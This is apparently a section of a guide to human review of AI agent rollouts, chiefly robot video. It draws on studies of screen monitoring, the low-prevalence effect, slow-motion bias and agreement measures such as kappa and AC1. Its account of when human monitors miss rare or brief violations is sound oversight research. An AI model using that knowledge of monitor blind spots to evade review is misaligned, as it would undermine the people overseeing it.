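Reviewers can save time by watching several rollouts side by side, as security staff do with cameras. In a study by Tickner and Poulton, people watching prison cameras for suspicious events detected 83% of them with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen, according to *Looking for trouble*. Wallace and colleagues also found that people detected fewer targets as the number of town-center scenes increased. Half of the camera operators they interviewed felt comfortable with no more than four screens.

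The prison figures suggest that watching nine screens doesn't impair performance, but other evidence is less favorable. *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays* reports that people looking for animals in briefly shown scenes took longer to respond as the number of scenes rose from one to two to four. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when the event is a fight in a prison yard, but it could matter a great deal when a robot's elbow brushes a glass for 30 milliseconds.

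The best number of screens also depends on what the team wants. If events are equally common on every screen, a reviewer who detects 64% of events on sixteen screens finds about as many as occur on 10.2 screens, compared with 3.3 for a reviewer who detects 83% on four. Reviewers therefore find more violations per hour when they watch more screens, which suits a team collecting examples of what can go wrong. A team that needs a correct verdict on each run should show one run at a time, because reviewers watching sixteen screens miss more than a third of the events.

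A second camera angle on the same run may reveal a contact that the first one hides. The camera studies don't show how well people watch two synchronized views, so the cautious choice is to watch the main view through once and then replay the run from the other angle.

### Why people miss rare events

Even an alert reviewer with one screen to watch and one question to answer may miss violations because they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated luggage screening. According to a summary by Näsholm and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

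Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, looked for the same effect in moving images. They showed people dashcam clips, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether the clip contained a hazard the driver would need to respond to, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. Each person did one session in which 220 of 440 clips contained a hazard and another in which only 20 of 500 did.

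The table shows the share of hazards people missed in four versions of the experiment, each with 16 participants.

| Feedback to viewers | Missed when 50% of clips had a hazard | Missed when 4% did |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| After every clip, with a chance to correct the answer first | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |

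In the first version, the false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4% as hazards became rare. The viewers' criterion c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while their sensitivity d′ hardly changed (2.31 and 2.53). They could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a hazard.

This shift makes sense for someone trying to minimize errors. Suppose 40 of 1,000 clips contain a hazard. At the rates measured when hazards were rare, viewers would miss about 16 hazards and raise 13 false alarms, for 29 errors. At the rates measured when hazards were common, they would miss 7 but raise 83 false alarms, for 90 errors. Feedback that marks each answer right or wrong therefore rewards the strict criterion.

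Safety teams usually care more about misses than false alarms. In this example, reviewers using the lenient criterion catch about nine more violations but raise roughly 70 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra violation caught. If missing a violation is worse than eight unnecessary second looks, the lenient criterion is the better choice. Scoring reviewers on overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss rare violations.

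The effect grows as hazards become rarer. In another version of the experiment, 32 viewers missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one and 56.9% when 1% did. The second figure is rough because each viewer saw only five hazards at that rate.

People also miss serious hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalyzed these data using danger ratings from 48 other drivers. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but with feedback after every clip, their miss rate for these hazards was still at least twice as high when hazards were rare. Rarity raised the miss rate by 12 percentage points for the most dangerous quarter of hazards and by 32 points for the least dangerous quarter. Rarity may therefore increase misses most for violations that only just cross a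 codebook's threshold.

Some of these errors could come from pressing the wrong button by accident. Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that people who keep pressing "no target" sometimes press it out of habit and can catch the mistake if they are able to correct it. In the road experiment, allowing corrections made little difference overall. It seems to have helped most with the obvious hazards, where rarity added only about 6 points to the miss rate when corrections were allowed. An "undo" button is easy to provide, but it won't help a reviewer who never recognized the violation.

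### Where the studies of rarity disagree

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that rarity affects the criterion. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

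Researchers disagree more about feedback. In the road experiment, the effect was no longer statistically significant without feedback, though Song and Wolfe reanalyzed the data and still found a small effect. Caruso and colleagues also found that feedback after every trial makes the criterion shift larger. They warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right.

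Reviewers of agent video are often in that position, but their feedback may be one-sided. In the hypothetical team from the first section, a second person checks every flag, but nobody rechecks the runs labeled safe. If the reviewers get the results, they hear about their false alarms but not their misses, which would presumably make them even more reluctant to flag a run.

*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) showed that rare targets can be harder to find even without feedback. For 24 minutes, people watched a continuous display of letter-like shapes drifting across a screen and pressed a key when they saw a T or an L. Others did the same search with still displays. Across both kinds of display, people found 48.4% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of the six-second periods, and 43.5% when they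 appeared in 10%. The detection rate was lowest for rare moving targets, at 37.3%.

False alarms did not fall detectably when targets were rare, so a stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation. In the moving displays, people mostly found targets near the upper center of the screen, which suggests they kept their eyes there and waited for shapes to drift past. A reviewer who does the same with robot video may see little of what happens at the edge of the counter.

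Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering should reduce sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues did not find a reduction on average. Both explanations could still be true if people sometimes drift off and also demand more evidence when they are paying attention. The remedies differ, since a break might restore attention but wouldn't necessarily change how much evidence people demand.

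How far these figures apply to rollouts is uncertain. A reviewer can replay a run, while the road clips lasted only a third of a second, so a miss rate of 40% or 57% would be a poor prediction. But more time doesn't remove the effect, which many earlier experiments found even when people could search still images for as long as they liked. The direction of the effect is safer to generalize than its size, and it suggests that reviewers will probably miss a larger share of violations in ordinary operation than on a benchmark built to provoke them.

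### What reduces misses of rare events

Warning reviewers that people often miss rare events doesn't seem to be enough. Kosovicheva and colleagues gave this warning to half the participants in the condition where hazards were rarest and urged them to look for the hazards, but it made no significant difference. The tendency to miss rare hazards also persisted even though each session lasted about half an hour and viewers could take a break every 60 clips. Breaks are still worth having because attention declines over time, but a team shouldn't count on them to keep reviewers from missing rare violations.

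Other remedies have also had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets, and feedback on each answer, into long stretches with few targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect from a more lenient criterion. Later work by Rich and colleagues found that a forced delay can reduce the criterion shift, so the evidence on slowing people down is mixed. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, found no benefit from splitting a search into two parts.

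A separate safety pass may still be useful despite that last result, because it removes a competing question, whereas Kunar and colleagues divided one search into smaller pieces. The result does suggest that the pass will help with divided attention but not with the effect of rarity.

Raising the share of violations in each batch is therefore the most promising approach, and a team can do this by adding clips with known violations. If 1 in 100 ordinary clips contains a violation, adding 10 known ones raises prevalence to 10%, for 10% more viewing. Reaching 50% would take 98 extra clips and nearly double the viewing. Short bursts of high prevalence require less extra viewing. A reviewer could start each session with 20 clips, half of them unsafe, and learn the right answer after each one before reviewing ordinary footage without feedback. The team can also measure the hit rate by hiding known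 violations among the ordinary clips.

The added clips need to cover the kinds of violation the team worries about. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters and mixed in trials with known targets and feedback. People then missed fewer targets, but they improved mainly at finding the letter that appeared most often in those trials. Eye tracking showed that they had learned to look for that letter's features and had not become more thorough or more willing to report a target. Practice at spotting collisions with glasses may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a gripper touching a sterile tray.

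Common violations don't keep people alert to rare ones. In a second experiment with drifting and still letters, Becker and colleagues included a target in half of all periods, but made one target common and the other rare. People still missed more of the rare one. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise concludes that adding unimportant targets is a poor remedy for missing rare ones. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A benchmark on which 70% of runs are unsafe could hide the same weakness in reviewers if nearly all its violations are of a few familiar kinds.

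Incentives can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, although prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. A team could give more credit for a confirmed rare violation than for a routine one, and avoid penalizing reasonable false alarms.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports success with two other methods. False feedback means telling people they missed targets that were never there. This might be harmless in a laboratory, but in safety review it would teach reviewers that safe behavior breaks the rules. Showing them real misses from earlier batches can make the same point without distorting their understanding of the codebook.

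A team might instead sort rollouts by an automatic risk score, so that some batches contain more violations without any added clips. The other batches then contain fewer violations, and their reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them. These low-risk batches most need known violations mixed in, if anyone reviews them.

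## Choosing playback speed

Reviewers with hundreds of mostly safe rollouts to watch will want to speed the video up, but they will want to slow it down to check a suspected event, such as the robot's elbow touching a glass. Fast-forward saves time, but reviewers can miss brief events. Slow motion can reveal a contact that is easy to miss at normal speed, but it may also make an act look more serious or more deliberate. Most of the evidence comes from sport and fishing, so applying it to agents is an inference.

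### Slow motion and the severity of a verdict

Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, tested 88 elite football referees from five European countries. Each referee judged 60 tackles from international matches, half at normal speed (about 3 seconds per clip) and half at a quarter of normal speed (about 12 seconds). The referees saw each tackle once and had ten seconds to choose between no card, a yellow card and a red card. Experienced former referees had already agreed on a reference decision for every tackle.

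Playback speed made little difference to accuracy. The referees matched the reference decision 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% at normal speed, a gap that may be due to chance (p = 0.11).

Slow motion did affect severity, multiplying the odds of a harsher sanction by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 3.7). The table shows the study's statistical model predictions for a typical referee judging a typical tackle that deserves a yellow card.

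| Decision | Normal speed | Slow motion |
|---|---|---|
| No card (too lenient) | 13% | 6% |
| Yellow card (correct) | 81% | 81% |
| Red card (too harsh) | 6% | 13% |

The referee is right equally often at both speeds, but most errors are too lenient at normal speed and too harsh in slow motion. This resembles a shift in criterion with no change in sensitivity. A safety team that compared playback speeds only by accuracy could miss this shift.

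The slow clips also stayed on screen four times as long, so the extra viewing time may have caused some of the difference. Spitz and colleagues suggest that later studies give both versions the same time on screen.

Slow motion seems to help more with questions of fact than with judgments of severity. In an earlier experiment with staged fouls, which Spitz and colleagues summarize, it improved referees' decisions about whether a foul had occurred, but not their choice of card. It helped especially at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be grappling at once. Someone reviewing robot video might find it easier to see in slow motion whether the elbow touched the glass, but no easier to judge how serious the contact was.

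### Slow motion and intent

Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people surveillance footage of a robbery that ended in a shooting. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had acted intentionally. The researchers then used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), 39 juries would have been unanimous for conviction before deliberating if they had seen the video at normal speed, compared with 150 if they had seen it in slow motion.

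The fourfold increase makes the effect on individual viewers look larger than it was, because all twelve members of a simulated jury had to agree. If the jurors were independent, the jury results correspond to about 76% of individuals favoring conviction at normal speed and 85% in slow motion.

The researchers found the same bias with a prohibited helmet-to-helmet tackle in American football. They think slow motion makes viewers feel that the person had more time to plan. Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* reports that telling viewers how much time had really passed, or showing them both speeds, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

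A study of football officials had a different result. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, tested 80 of the 100 officials who handled matches in England's top two divisions at the time. The officials watched 60 incidents from foreign leagues. The referee on the pitch had treated a third of these as ordinary fouls, a third as yellow-card offenses and a third as red-card offenses. Officials saw two clips of each incident, either both at normal speed, both at quarter speed or one at each speed. They then rated how heavy the contact was, whether it was deliberate and what sanction it deserved.

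The officials called 53.8% of incidents deliberate after two slow clips and 56.3% after two clips at normal speed, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of slow motion that runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so slow motion probably did not make these officials much more likely to see intent.

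In slow motion, the officials rated yellow-card incidents as less severe and red-card incidents as more severe than they did at normal speed, which made the two easier to tell apart. Mather and Breivik suggest that slow motion may therefore help officials. However, the officials agreed with a panel of senior referees on 55.4% of sanctions in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed, so the clearer distinction did not bring their decisions closer to the panel's.

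### Why the results differ

Expertise may explain why the English officials did not show the bias that Caruso, Burns and Converse found in the general public. Officials are practiced at applying specific criteria to a tackle, while a member of the public may rely more on an overall impression. But expertise can't explain why the two groups of elite referees differed. Both groups had to choose a sanction, yet only the referees studied by Spitz and colleagues gave harsher sanctions overall in slow motion.

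The two studies' footage differed in ways that could matter. Spitz and colleagues showed the same three seconds of action at both speeds. Mather and Breivik showed officials every incident twice and made every clip six seconds long, so a quarter-speed clip covered only 1.5 seconds of action around the contact, with less of the build-up. A referee who sees three seconds of a tackle only once may give the player the benefit of the doubt, and could be less cautious after a second look. Neither study tested this explanation.

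The form of the question may also matter. The English officials had to answer "deliberate" or "not deliberate", so a small change in impression would often not change their answer. A rating scale can register smaller changes. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, asked 102 people to rate the intent behind four basketball fouls from 0 to 10. Each person saw every foul at normal speed, half speed and quarter speed. Ratings were higher at quarter speed than at normal speed, but only by about 0.28 standard deviations.

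Hüttner and colleagues displayed the playback speed on the video for about half of their viewers. These viewers gave lower ratings of intent overall, but slowing the video raised their ratings just as much as it raised the other viewers' ratings. Mather and Breivik did not tell their officials the playback speed and still found no overall bias. Knowledge of the speed is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the results conflict.

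Newer work supports the idea that slow motion makes actions look more intentional. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (2026) reports four experiments with 81 to 104 people each. Three used animated stick figures committing fouls or attacking someone with an axe or a gun, and the fourth used real sports footage. People generally attributed more intent as the video slowed, with a steady trend in the last three experiments. Since the effect also appeared with stick figures, it could plausibly occur with robots.

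Safety reviewers can avoid most questions about intent if the codebook defines violations as observable acts, but they may still have to judge whether a robot moved recklessly or had time to stop. If slow motion makes people feel that a gunman had longer to think, it may have a similar effect when they judge how long a robot had to react.

### When football officials may use slow motion

The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of football, separates these two kinds of question. Its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* generally limits slow motion to facts, such as where an offense took place, the point of contact in a foul or handball, and whether the ball left the pitch. Officials should use normal speed to judge the intensity of a challenge and to decide whether a handball is an offense. The Premier League's *Serious foul play* guidance likewise calls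 for full speed to judge intensity and slow motion to find the point of contact.

Researchers disagree about the restriction. Spitz and colleagues recommend judging intent and the risk to an opponent only at normal speed, and doubt that reminding officials about slow motion would be enough. Mather and Breivik think football could relax the restriction because they found no consistent bias.

The restriction is probably worth adopting for agent video. Judging severity at normal speed adds only a few seconds of replay, and neither football study found that slow motion made sanctions significantly more accurate. A team would therefore lose little by adopting it, even if Mather and Breivik turn out to be right.

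Half speed may be a good compromise for finding contacts. Viewers in Hüttner and colleagues' study missed about 16% of the fouls overall. They identified more fouls at half speed than at normal speed, but not clearly more at quarter speed than at half speed. Half speed also did not detectably raise their ratings of intent. Every clip contained a foul, though, so the study can't show whether slower playback would also produce more false alarms.

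### Fast-forward review

Fisheries use accelerated video to check what boats catch. In *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program* (Stahl and Carnes, 2020), three former onboard observers reviewed footage at 4, 8 or 16 times normal speed, slowing or pausing it when they spotted a catch. Stahl and Carnes compared the reviewers' counts with those of observers who had been on the boats. A reviewer would get through about three hauls a week at normal speed, compared with ten at 4×.

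At every speed, the reviewers counted the fish that the crew kept about as well as the onboard observers did, but discarded animals were harder to count. At 8×, the onboard observers counted on average 1.10 to 1.51 discarded animals for each one a reviewer counted, depending on the reviewer. Two reviewers did worst at 16×, while the third did about equally badly at 4× and 16×.

NOAA Fisheries' *Electronic Monitoring Demonstrates Effectiveness, Efficiency in Pacific Longline Fisheries* (2020) concludes that 8× was best, because reviewers lost focus at 4× and missed events at 16×. The evidence for a single best speed is weak. The study could not compare 4× and 16× on the same footage as planned because the set of reviews was incomplete, and the 8× reviews covered different trips. Even at 8× alone, the average ratio for discarded animals varied widely across trips, from 1.16 to 1.48. No group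 watched at normal speed.

Reviewing robot video at 8× would be risky in any case, because a robot can brush against a glass and move on in a fraction of a second. Stahl and Carnes considered these fisheries well suited to fast review because the animals are large and the hooks are widely spaced, with one coming up about every 16 seconds, or every two seconds at 8×.

When a video plays s times faster, an event that lasts d seconds stays on screen for d/s seconds. Suppose the kitchen robot's elbow touches a glass for 30 milliseconds and the glass rocks for half a second. The table assumes the camera recorded 30 frames per second and the reviewer's screen shows 60 images per second. Above 2×, the screen can't show every recorded frame, so the player skips some.

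| Playback speed | Time the rocking stays on screen | Recorded frames shown | Chance that a frame of the contact appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 500 ms | All | 90% |
| 2× | 250 ms | All | 90% |
| 4× | 125 ms | 1 in 2 | 45% |
| 8× | 63 ms | 1 in 4 | 23% |
| 16× | 31 ms | 1 in 8 | 11% |

At 8×, the reviewer effectively watches a recording with 7.5 frames per second, however good the camera was. The rocking also lasts much less than the quarter of a second that the eyes typically rest on one spot, so a reviewer looking at the plate could easily miss it. Even at 2×, where all the frames appear, each one is visible for only 17 milliseconds.

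An event that lasts d seconds stays on screen for at least t seconds if playback is no faster than d/t times normal speed. If t is a quarter of a second, half a second of rocking can be played at up to 2×, and a two-second intrusion near someone's hand at up to 8×. A drawer that stays open for the last 20 seconds of a run remains visible at much higher speeds. The quarter-second minimum is a rough guide, because reviewers can still miss an event that stays on screen that long.

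Teams can therefore use fast-forward to look for long-lasting violations, or to get through stretches where telemetry shows no movement. They should not use it to rule out brief contacts. In the fishing study, after watching a haul, reviewers checked the boat's sensor data for changes that didn't match any catch they had marked, then rewatched those parts of the video. People reviewing robot video could do the same with spikes in contact force.

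### A procedure for agent video

The table combines these findings into a procedure for robot video. None of the evidence in the last column comes from agents, so every step is an inference that needs to be tested on agents.

| Step | Playback | What the reviewer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch the whole run | Normal speed | Notes the time of anything suspicious and gives a first impression of its force | The short time that brief events stay on screen in fast-forward |
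| 2. Establish the facts | Half speed, then frame by frame | Decides whether contact occurred, what touched what and in which order | Football and basketball experiments; IFAB's rule |
| 3. Judge severity | Normal speed | Judges force or recklessness, if the codebook asks for it | IFAB's rule; results from Spitz and colleagues, though Mather and Breivik disagree |

The procedure adds little time when a run contains few suspicious moments. For a one-minute run with three two-second moments, the half-speed replays take 12 seconds and the final replays take 6 seconds, plus the time spent stepping through frames.

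Returning to normal speed may not fully undo the effects of slow motion. Mather and Breivik cite earlier experiments in which normal movement looked up to 30% faster after people had watched slow motion for a while. In their own study, officials rated contact as heavier when they saw the slow clip first than when they saw the normal-speed clip first. The order did not significantly affect their judgments of intent or sanctions.

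Reviewers should therefore record their first impression of force before slowing the video. If the contact seems heavier on the final viewing, the team can compare both impressions with sensor data or ask someone who has not seen the slow version. Reviewers should also use neutral words to note what to check, such as "elbow and glass, 12.4 seconds". In an experiment with 300 people, *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias* (2024) found that judgments of responsibility depended partly on whether the accompanying information described the act as "hit", "harm" or "kill".

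Reviewers should calculate speeds and durations from timestamps, because people are poor at estimating them from slowed-down or sped-up video. *Time and video speed perception* (Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues, 2025) tested 177 people with videos of everyday actions such as pouring tea. When the video ran 2.3 times slower than normal, viewers thought on average it was only about 1.7 times slower and overestimated the action's real duration by 14% to 34%, depending on how they gave their answer. When it ran 2.3 times faster, they thought it was about 1.8 times faster and underestimated the duration by 22% to 37%.

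A reviewer who makes the same mistake with slow-motion video will think the robot moved more slowly than it did, and could miss a breach of a speed limit. Displaying the playback speed and a running clock should help with factual questions such as how fast the robot moved, even though Hüttner and colleagues found that a speed label did not stop slow motion from raising ratings of intent.

Recordings of computer-use agents need a different first pass. A video made from one screenshot per action has no normal speed, because the real time between screenshots varies. The reviewer also has to read what is on the screen, so stepping through the screenshots one at a time, with the real time of each action beside it, probably works better. The reviewer can watch a continuous screen recording at normal speed and pause whenever a dialog box appears.

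A simulator would allow a better test of force judgments than football does, because it can record the actual force of each contact. The football studies had to compare referees with panels of other referees, since nobody has an objective measure of a player's intent. A team could show one group of reviewers contacts at normal speed and another group the same contacts at quarter speed, give both groups the same total viewing time, and compare their force ratings with the simulator's record. This would show whether slow motion makes reviewers more accurate or just leads them to rate contacts as more forceful.

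## Measuring agreement when violations are rare

When violations are rare, two reviewers can agree on nearly all clips and still disagree about most of the violations. One common measure of agreement can then be high while another is low for the same verdicts.

### Four measures of the same verdicts

Suppose two reviewers independently watch 1,000 clips. Each flags 20, but they have only 10 of these in common.

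| | Second reviewer flags it | Second reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer passes it | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of clips to which both reviewers give the same verdict, here (10 + 970) / 1,000, or 98%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 970 clips both judged safe, and two reviewers who never flagged anything would score 100%.

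Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the chance agreement, κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe). If each reviewer flagged a random 2% of clips, both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 of the clips and both would pass 0.98 × 0.98, so Pe is 0.9608. With Po at 0.98, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more reviewers.

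Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1, a more stable alternative to kappa. It has the same form but replaces Pe with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of clips that the reviewers flag. When π is 2% and observed agreement is 98%, this term is 0.0392 and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), or about 0.98.

Positive agreement leaves out the clips that both reviewers passed. It is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of clips both reviewers flagged, and b and c are the numbers each flagged alone. Here that is 20/40, or 50%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) traces the idea to Cicchetti and Feinstein, who suggested reporting it alongside the same figure for negative verdicts. Negative agreement here is 99%.

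| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 98% | How often do two reviewers give a clip the same verdict? |
| Kappa | 0.49 | How much better do they agree than if they had flagged as many clips at random? |
| AC1 | 0.98 | How much do they agree beyond lucky guesses, if they guess only on a few hard clips? |
| Positive agreement | 50% | When one reviewer flags a clip, how often does the other? |

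Positive agreement is usually the most useful of these to a safety team, which mainly wants to know whether a different reviewer would have caught the same violations. The violation rate alone would not show that the two reviewers disagree about half of the clips they flagged, because both report a rate of 2%.

### The dispute over kappa

Many researchers think kappa understates agreement when one verdict is rare. If the two reviewers had agreed on 98% of clips but each had flagged half of them, kappa would have been 0.96 instead of 0.49. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 X-rays. Kappa is 0.63 when they see the disease progressing in about 37% of the X-rays and lower when they see it in 80%, although they agree equally often.

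According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023), Gwet blames kappa's estimate of chance agreement, which treats every verdict as random. A reviewer who passes a clip in which the robot never goes near anything fragile is not guessing. Gwet's model assumes that reviewers flip a fair coin on some clips and are certain about the rest. It estimates the share of clips on which reviewers guess as 4π(1 − π), about 8% in the example, and they would agree by chance on half of those.

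Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that high agreement is easier to reach when one verdict is rare, so a measure that corrects for chance should fall, but AC1 rises. They also find it odd that AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), because that is how often two reviewers would disagree if each flagged a share π of clips at random.

This is a serious problem when violations are rare. If the two reviewers in the example had each flagged 20 clips at random, they would have agreed on about 96% of clips, with a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.96. AC1 would still have been 0.96 if they had flagged no clips in common.

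When both reviewers flag the same share π of clips, κ = (positive agreement − π) / (1 − π). If violations are rare, π is close to zero and kappa is almost the same as positive agreement. In the example, kappa is 0.49 and positive agreement is 50%. Kappa therefore doesn't understate how well the reviewers agree about violations. It is a poor measure of how often they agree about clips in general, but percent agreement already measures that.

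Some of the evidence for AC1 partly assumes its conclusion. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many measures on a million tables and found AC1 among the best, but its benchmark was a measure called G, which is twice the percent agreement, minus one. Anyone who doubts that percent agreement is the right standard for rare events has no reason to accept the result. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the B-statistic, which would be 0.98 in the example because the safe clips dominate it too.

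Kappa is undefined if both reviewers pass every clip, which can easily happen in a small batch, and it can be unstable when there are few flags. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did. But AC1's stability is not much help when it measures the wrong thing.

Neither measure is safe to compare across sets of clips with different prevalence. Suppose two reviewers make their errors independently, and each has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, like the hypothetical team in the first section.

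| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 76% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 15% |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows. Kappa falls at 1% because most of their flags are false alarms, and they seldom raise the same false alarm. This is a problem for anyone who uses the flags. AC1 rises because there are more safe clips to agree on.

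Verbal labels add to the confusion. Landis and Koch called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", but acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Some researchers use the same labels for AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* describes a pair of clinicians whose agreement on a personality disorder was moderate by kappa (0.565) and substantial by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke reject this practice, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In the worked example, applying the labels to AC1 instead of kappa would change the agreement from "moderate" to "almost perfect", even though the verdicts are the same.

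### Robot episodes and accident reports

Two data sets from 2026 show how much the choice of measure can matter. In *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged 3,360 episodes in which general-purpose AI models controlled simulated robot arms. They judged nine behaviors, such as whether the model located the right object and whether it chose movements that made sense for the task.

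In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had three aviation experts read accident reports and list what they found in each of eight categories, including events, technical factors and contributing factors. For 232 reports, the study compared whether each expert had listed anything in a category.

The table shows two judgments from each study. The last column gives the chance that a second annotator chose the rarer verdict if the first one did. That column, the share of rare verdicts and the AC1 values for aviation are calculated from the published figures.

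| Judgment | All three agreed | Share of rarer verdict | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on rarer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: located the right object | 97.4% | 3% | 0.72 | 0.98 | 73% |
| Robot: chose sensible movements | 99.9% | 1% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Aviation: has a contributing factor | 94.8% | 2% | 0.06 | 0.96 | 8% |
| Aviation: has a technical factor | 91.4% | 28% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 90% |

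The annotators agreed much less about when the model failed to locate the object than about when it succeeded, and the kappa of 0.72 describes this well. Zhang and colleagues say that kappa understates agreement on this judgment because the model nearly always located the object. But kappa can be high even when failures are rare. Failures to choose sensible movements were even rarer, and kappa for that judgment was 0.97 because the annotators almost always agreed on which episodes had them.

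The aviation figures are more extreme. In 220 of the 232 reports, all three experts found no contributing factor. In the other 12, one or two experts found one, and the published kappa implies that only one expert did in 11 of the 12. The result for events was similar, with 94.4% unanimity and a kappa of 0.05, probably because nearly every accident report describes an event and the experts disagreed about the few exceptions.

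The three experts rarely agreed on a contributing factor, even though their percent agreement and AC1 were higher for contributing factors than for technical factors. The category was meant for circumstances that didn't fit better elsewhere, so in some cases all three may have noticed the same fact but listed it in different categories. A safety team would need to know whether reviewers missed a fact or only classified it differently, because clearer categories would fix only the second problem.

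*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among annotators who checked descriptions of machine-learning datasets. AC1 was as high as 0.93 for details that papers rarely mention, because the annotators agreed that the details were missing. It was lowest, at −0.09, for the dataset's publisher, which some annotators took to mean the website hosting the data and others the publication venue or the researchers' institution. A very low score on one question can therefore be a sign that a rule needs rewriting.

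VABench also reports a kappa of 0.98 for whether the model corrected its errors as it went along. Annotators answered this question only for episodes that a majority had already judged to contain an error, so the figure excludes the most important disagreement, which is about whether an error occurred at all. A safety team would likewise leave out disagreement about whether a violation occurred if it measured agreement on severity only after a majority had confirmed the violation.

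### Agreement on timing

Two reviewers who flag the same clip may have seen different violations. If they also mark when each violation began, the team can check whether they mean the same one. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes a similar problem with text, where annotators may highlight passages with different boundaries and someone has to decide which ones correspond.

Comparing verdicts frame by frame still overstates agreement when violations are rare. In a one-minute video at 30 frames per second, two reviewers who each mark a different one-second violation still agree on 1,740 of 1,800 frames, or 97%.

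A better method is to pair the two reviewers' events when their times fall within a set tolerance, using each event in at most one pair. If the reviewers mark n₁ and n₂ events and M pairs are found, agreement is 2M / (n₁ + n₂), which is positive agreement applied to events. Suppose one reviewer marks violations at 8.0, 23.0 and 47.0 seconds, and the other at 8.3, 23.9 and 55.0 seconds.

| Tolerance | Pairs | Agreement on events | Average difference within pairs |
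|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 | 33% | 0.3 s |
| 1 s | 2 | 67% | 0.6 s |
| 10 s | 3 | 100% | 3.1 s |

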